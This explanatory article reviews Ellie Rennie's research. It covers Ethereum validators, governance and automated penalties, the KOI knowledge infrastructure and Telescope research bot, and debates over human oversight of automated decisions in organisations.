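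Rennie wrote that attestations pause during a leak, which appears to be a mistake. Finality pauses, but active validators continue to attest. The network needs votes to identify which validators are active and to return to two-thirds agreement.

### Do validators need protection from politics?

Rennie thought most explanations of blockchains were incomplete. They start with incentives, holding that a network works because its designers choose rewards and penalties that make honesty profitable, but many blockchains with good designs have failed to last. She drew on John Hartley and Jason Potts's theory that culture creates groups, which then produce shared knowledge. In her account, validators form such a group by continually sorting useful members from lazy or hostile ones, and the knowledge they produce is an agreed record of who owns what.

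This also links Ethereum to the idea of a contribution system. Unlike a swimming club, which limits how many people can join, Ethereum lets anyone in and then excludes those who do not contribute. Everyone who uses the network benefits from its security, but only validators earn the rewards. Rennie described these rewards using the economists Terence Kealey and Martin Ricketts's theory of "contribution goods", which benefit contributors more than other people.

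She then asked what would happen if developers used this group for other jobs. Some already let validators' deposits provide security for other protocols. Rennie retold a more dangerous hypothetical from a 2023 blog post by Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of Ethereum. In it, validators begin voting every hour on the price of a currency, and those whose votes stray from the median pay a penalty. The service works well and expands to other currencies. In 2034 a political crisis leaves Brazil with two rival digital currencies, each with its own supporters abroad. Validators must choose which exchange rate is correct, and the dispute spreads through the community until Ethereum splits into two blockchains.

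The story has a partial precedent in Myanmar, where the government in exile issued its own digital currency on the Stellar blockchain in opposition to the military administration. But the government in exile did not ask Stellar's validators to decide what the currency was worth, so they did not become involved in the dispute in the way Buterin feared.

Buterin advised keeping such tasks away from the validators. Rennie went further and suggested that Ethereum's "machine culture" might one day deserve protection from human politics, perhaps through something like a UNESCO convention.

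One objection is that a convention protecting validators would in practice protect the people who own and run them. These owners pay the deposits, choose the software and collect the rewards, and the convention might also give them an argument against ordinary regulation. Human politics is also part of Ethereum itself. Its developers propose changes in open meetings, and operators decide whether to install them. In 2016, after someone exploited a flaw in an investment fund called The DAO, people running the network disagreed about whether to adopt a change to the software. Their disagreement was enough, without any foreign currency or government, to split the network into Ethereum and Ethereum Classic.

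Rennie acknowledged these human groups and mentioned the 2016 split, but she held that they all depend on the agreement between machines. That is true while the software is running, but the agreement also depends on people, who wrote its rules and chose to install them. Buterin's narrower warning still holds, because developers can avoid asking validators to settle political questions without believing that validators have a culture or that it deserves protection.

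### Who answers for an automated rule

If an Ethereum operator's power fails during an inactivity leak, the software reduces her deposit exactly as it would for someone trying to sabotage the network, even though she has done nothing dishonest. Developers could change the rule through an upgrade, but only if enough operators installed it, and that would probably be too late to help her. The developers can say that operators chose to run the software, but any operator can reply that one person's choice made no difference.

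In principle, a SourceCred member with a low score was in a better position. Protocol Labs Research said that communities should keep "humans in the loop" by controlling the weights themselves, and a correction would apply to past work too. But the member still had to persuade the others, and someone had to know which setting to change. Participants had a simpler safeguard with the researchers' own bot, since they could take a question to Rennie or a complaint to RMIT's ethics committee.

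Ethereum has no office like that because anyone who could refund an honest operator could also come under government pressure to punish a particular one. Buterin and Rennie wanted to keep out that kind of political interference. The drawback is that the operator with the power cut has nobody to ask for a refund.

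## AI and knowledge inside organisations, 2024 to 2026

Rennie's recent work concerns software that would let AI systems use more of an organisation's knowledge, under rules the organisation sets. Unlike Ethereum, an ordinary organisation usually has someone who can correct an automated mistake. That person often relies on knowledge that an AI system cannot read because nobody has written it down, such as which exceptions a manager tends to allow.

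### The automated knowledge project

Organisations create value partly by combining what many people know, and generative AI lets one person draw on a large body of knowledge using ordinary language. In its description of the project Rennie co-leads with Jason Potts, ADM+S suggests AI systems could rival large organisations in some kinds of productivity. The researchers ask whether these systems will compete with organisations or complement them.

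They have four objectives:

- develop a new theory of the firm that includes the role of AI
- document and compare what organisations do in response to automated technologies
- produce evidence on how different ways of governing AI affect what organisations can do, separately and in networks
- compare the performance of standard AI tools with customised ones, including their effects on efficiency, accuracy and social innovation.

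A theory of the firm explains why companies exist when people could simply trade with one another. Economists are still working out how AI might change that explanation. Rock and Talamàs (2025) proposed a series of research questions about how firms might adapt to much more powerful AI.

The project's partners are BlockScience, the engineering firm that first designed KOI, and Metagov, the research network. Michael Zargham, who works on the project, is BlockScience's founder and chief executive. Metagov's *Govbase Labs* page names him and Rennie among the network's research directors, so the researchers have good access to Metagov but also help to run the organisation they study.

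### The firm as a store of routines

The project's central idea is artificial organisational intelligence (AOI), an organisation's capacity to make its knowledge readable and governable by people and machines. *Building the Loop* (Rennie, Nabben and colleagues, 2026) sets out the idea in the proceedings of EPIC, a conference on ethnography in industry. Its seven authors include Potts and Zargham. ADM+S funded the research for the paper, and Rennie's Future Fellowship funded work on Telescope and the related note-taking tools.

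Rennie and colleagues reviewed several theories of the firm and relied most on the one developed by the economists Richard Nelson and Sidney Winter, who described a firm as a population of routines. These are "regular and predictable patterns of activity" that carry know-how over time. Employees often follow a routine without being able to explain all of it, and managers keep or drop routines according to their results. The anthropologist Julian Orr found, for example, that Xerox technicians taught each other to diagnose faults by telling stories. The company's official databases did not contain this expertise.

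Rennie and colleagues argue that most workplace AI tools use a firm's data without connecting it to the routines and rules behind it. With AOI, someone could "talk to an organisation" instead of one of its representatives. For example, a new volunteer might ask a charity's chatbot how to claim a train fare. A chatbot with access only to the expenses policy would give the written rule. With AOI, the chatbot might also find the discussion in which the treasurer agreed to an exception, if the charity let volunteers see that discussion.

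Rennie and colleagues do not expect AI to replace organisations, but they think AOI could particularly help small ones. Large firms have had an advantage because it usually costs less to coordinate people inside one firm than across many. If separate groups could share knowledge cheaply, they could work together without merging or moving everything into one database. The argument is plausible, but the researchers did not measure costs, and large firms could use the same tools to coordinate their own departments better.

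### How KOI works

Rennie and colleagues compare KOI to duct tape because it connects the chat platforms, documents and databases that an organisation already uses. At a Metagov seminar in August 2024, Coco, Miller and colleagues argued in *Introducing KOI* that traditional top-down data management does not suit groups without a hierarchy, which need to govern their knowledge collectively.

A KOI network consists of nodes, which are programs that store, process and exchange knowledge. An organisation can run one node or several. BlockScience's *KOI-net Protocol Specification Draft v1.0* covers only the messages between nodes, so each organisation decides what happens inside its own nodes.

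Suppose a tenants' union has written a guide to rent appeals, and a legal clinic wants to use it.

1. The union's node gives the guide a reference identifier, which works like a library call number. Anyone who has the identifier can ask for the guide, but the identifier does not contain the text.
2. The clinic's node asks to receive news about documents of this type, and the union's node agrees. It then sends a "new" signal. The signal may contain only the identifier, or it may also include the time and a hash, a short code that helps the clinic check whether it has the same version.
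3. If the clinic wants the guide, its node requests the full text. The union's node can take into account who is asking when it decides whether to send it.
4. If the union revises the guide, its node sends an "update" signal. If the union withdraws the guide, its node sends "forget".

The clinic's node would normally delete its copy when it receives a "forget" signal, but it does not have to. BlockScience describes the signals as "messages, not operations", and each node determines its own response. This protects the clinic's control over its own records, but it also means the union needs the clinic's promise to delete the guide, as it would if it had sent the guide by email.

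An organisation can connect an LLM to its node so that people can ask questions about the records in ordinary language. Metagov's early version used ChatGPT with a retrieval system, which finds relevant records and gives them to the model with the question. Rennie and colleagues acknowledge in a footnote that OpenAI's training and rules still influence the answers. A group can choose another model or develop its own, but developing one takes money and skills that many small groups lack.

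KOI can hold instructions about who may see a record and how an LLM may use it. Withholding the record from the LLM is probably safer than telling it to keep part of the record private, because it may not follow the instruction.

### Telescope and a withdrawn post

In communities such as SourceCred, a message the Telescope bot collected often made little sense without the surrounding discussion. Rennie and colleagues connected Telescope to KOI to keep that context as well.

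In the newer version, after the person who wrote a flagged Slack or Discord message agrees to the bot's private request, a plugin called KOI Sync copies the message into the researcher's files in Obsidian, a note-taking program. The researcher can add tags, links and observations, then send the notes back to the group. She can choose whether a colleague, the community or an LLM may read each note.

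One Metagov contributor approved a Slack post for the research but changed their mind shortly afterwards. The contributor returned to the bot's private message and selected "Revoke". This sent a delete signal with the post's reference identifier, and the plugin removed the post from the ethnographer's Obsidian files. The post stayed in Metagov's Slack, where the group could keep discussing it. The identifier remained in the research system, with a record of the deletion but not the post's content, so the researchers could still follow the notes around it.

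A Metagov contributor could withdraw one post and remain in the study. This was more flexible than the terms for the researchers' earlier Discord server, under which all comments by a participant who withdrew were left out of publications. The group could also keep using a remark that the researchers could not use.

Rennie and colleagues wrote that "the infrastructure enforces those decisions in real time". That was true of the ethnographer's files, because the plugin acted on the signal. In a larger network, another organisation could ignore the signal and keep its copy. An LLM might also have repeated the post in an answer before the author withdrew it. People who give consent therefore need to know who else will receive their words and whether those recipients have agreed to delete them.

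The remaining record lets an ethics committee check that the researchers respected the withdrawal. But an identifier is meant to lead back to a record, and this post was still on Slack, so another member might be able to work out which post its author had withdrawn. Someone who regretted criticising a colleague might prefer to leave no trace in the research system.

Telescope also lets the people in a study see the researcher's notes sooner. Ethnographers traditionally publish an account after their fieldwork, but Rennie and colleagues can share notes while the group is still discussing the subject. Members can correct a misunderstanding early, though they may speak more carefully once they know a chatbot might quote the researcher's view of them. Rennie and colleagues accept that ethnographers always influence the groups they study, and they see the system as a way to make that influence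 visible.

### From a human in the loop to "building the loop"

A human in the loop is a person who oversees an automated decision, such as an official who must approve a computer's recommendation to stop someone's welfare payment. Rennie and colleagues want organisations to give more attention to the work before this approval, including deciding what information the computer receives and who can change its rules.

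They drew on *Lost in the Loop*, a 2024 paper by Jake Goldenfein of the University of Melbourne that has since become a chapter in *Global Governance by Data* (2026), edited by Gavin Sullivan, Fleur Johns and Dimitri Van Den Meerssche. Goldenfein argued that the law often treats the human decision-maker as a last line of defence, which draws attention away from the companies that advised on, designed and built the software, and from the people with authority to specify what it should do. In the welfare example, the official signs the decision, but a contractor may have chosen the data and a senior manager may have set the threshold.

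Goldenfein also leads a related project at the Centre. In the project summary, *Humans, Machines, and Decision Responsibility*, the Centre warns that a human in the loop sometimes acts as a "rubber stamp". That person may then take the blame for a decision that others largely determined.

There is some evidence that human oversight can make results worse. Oxford Law Blogs' *Putting a Human in the Loop* (2024) reported that human involvement increased the uptake of automated decision-making but reduced its accuracy. Rennie and colleagues wrote more generally that empirical studies show human oversight "rarely corrects algorithmic bias".

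In *Three legal forms of human oversight of AI and ADM*, Goldenfein (2026) agrees that studies consistently find human oversight does not improve performance, but he criticises researchers for generalising from "highly stylised experiments and simulations". He distinguishes three legal roles for the overseer (final decision-maker, system operator and "supply chain input"), each of which creates a different relationship with the organisation that controls the system. An official with time to read the file and authority to reject the recommendation may do much better than a contractor who has a few seconds for each case.

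Rennie and colleagues call their alternative "building the loop", in which people deliberately assemble and jointly govern the system that supplies an organisation's knowledge to AI. At the charity with the expenses chatbot, volunteers and staff could decide which discussions the chatbot may use, who may see its answers and how to correct a misleading record. An ethnographer could add context, for example by noting that the treasurer had meant the exception to apply only during a rail strike.

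This could prevent some errors that a person checking the final output would miss, but a final check is still needed because an LLM can misread a correct record. The charity may not notice the mistake until the volunteer has bought her ticket.

Rennie and colleagues concede that their approach is "not an answer to questions of liability or regulation", although they hope that shared rules within organisations could reduce harm. If the chatbot wrongly promised to refund the volunteer's fare, the mistake might come from the ethnographer's note, the charity's settings, BlockScience's software or the LLM. KOI's signals could help investigators find out who changed a record, but they would not determine who owed her the money. Involving more people in building the system could make responsibility harder to assign, much as Ethereum's developers and operators can each blame the other's choices.

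### Coco's fieldwork and the failure of Govbase

Brooke Ann Coco, a PhD student at RMIT and a co-author of *Building the Loop*, has done the closest study of KOI in daily use. Rennie is one of her supervisors, according to ADM+S's *Brooke Coco* profile. Coco's main field site is Metagov, and her ethnography there also contributes to KOI's design.

Coco described this work at a conference in November 2025, and the media scholar Axel Bruns took notes. In *Developing a Knowledge Organisation Infrastructure*, Bruns (2025) reports that Metagov's members work across several platforms, which scatters their discussions and records. AI tools might help bring this material together, but they need well-organised data.

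Govbase, Metagov's open database of projects and tools in online governance, had already deteriorated. It relied on unstated conventions, outgrew its original software and became what Bruns, summarising Coco's talk, called a "data swamp". Nobody was specifically responsible for looking after the data, and members could not use it in their daily work. The KOI working group has since begun developing guidelines for shared data.

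A research network that specialises in governance struggled to maintain the Govbase database, which suggests that maintenance may be a bigger obstacle for KOI than the technology. An ordinary workplace may struggle too. KOI can notify every node that a record has changed, but someone first has to notice that the record is wrong. Until then, the network may spread the error. Rennie and colleagues describe the ethnographer as a "context-librarian" who tags, links and sets permissions for material. Few organisations employ an ethnographer, so most would have to give this work to existing staff or hire someone.

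### Whether readable routines expose workers

Unwritten knowledge can protect the people who have it. If Xerox had recorded its technicians' stories, new employees could have learned from them, but managers could also have seen who departed from the official repair manual. A company might use such records to discipline people or train cheaper replacements.

Rennie and colleagues' main safeguard is permissions. An organisation can set rules about who may use a record, an ethnographer can withhold a note from an LLM, and a participant can withdraw a post. Rennie and colleagues say that collecting every conversation by default raises ethical concerns, and researchers using Telescope also avoid doing so.

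These safeguards suit Metagov, an open collective whose members can help make the rules. In a company, the employer would probably control the node. A technician could refuse to let a researcher use her story but might find it harder to refuse her manager, particularly if the company treated contributing as part of the job. Permissions would protect her only if employees had a say in setting them or the law limited what the employer could do with the records.

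KOI also does not require Telescope's form of consent. The software inventory in BlockScience's *koi* repository lists tools for Metagov's version that monitor Slack and load earlier messages. Metagov planned to use the 2024 seminar to discuss how members could opt in or out and which messages KOI could access. Another organisation could connect its whole chat history without asking the people who wrote it.

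### The promised comparison of AI tools

*Building the Loop* mainly describes methods and their use in one setting. The withdrawal case shows that a particular safeguard worked once. Rennie and colleagues did not report whether KOI helped Metagov's members find information faster, make better decisions or avoid mistakes. They also did not compare standard AI tools with customised ones, although the project had promised to.

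Kelsie Nabben, the paper's second author, had already studied an organisation that connected an LLM to its knowledge management system through a chat interface. Nabben used that case in *AI as a constituted system* (2024) to examine the practical work of running and governing AI, so that study does not provide the comparison either.

A week before the paper appeared, ADM+S reported plans to return annotated research material to Metagov's knowledge base (*Brooke Coco presents research in USA and visits partner organisation Cornell Tech*, 2026). At a Metagov seminar on 1 April, after the paper appeared, Rennie, Coco, Nabben and the software developer Luke Miller presented Telescope, Obsidian and KOI as a way to do ethnography with large amounts of data from several sources.

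A fair comparison would need at least three versions of the same chatbot: one without the organisation's records, one with the records in an ordinary searchable folder, and one with the records in KOI. If the researchers compared only the first and third, KOI would probably look useful just because its chatbot had more information. The folder version would show whether KOI's identifiers, permissions and annotations added anything. The researchers would also have to count the hours people spent maintaining each system, since Govbase failed partly because nobody was responsible for maintaining it.
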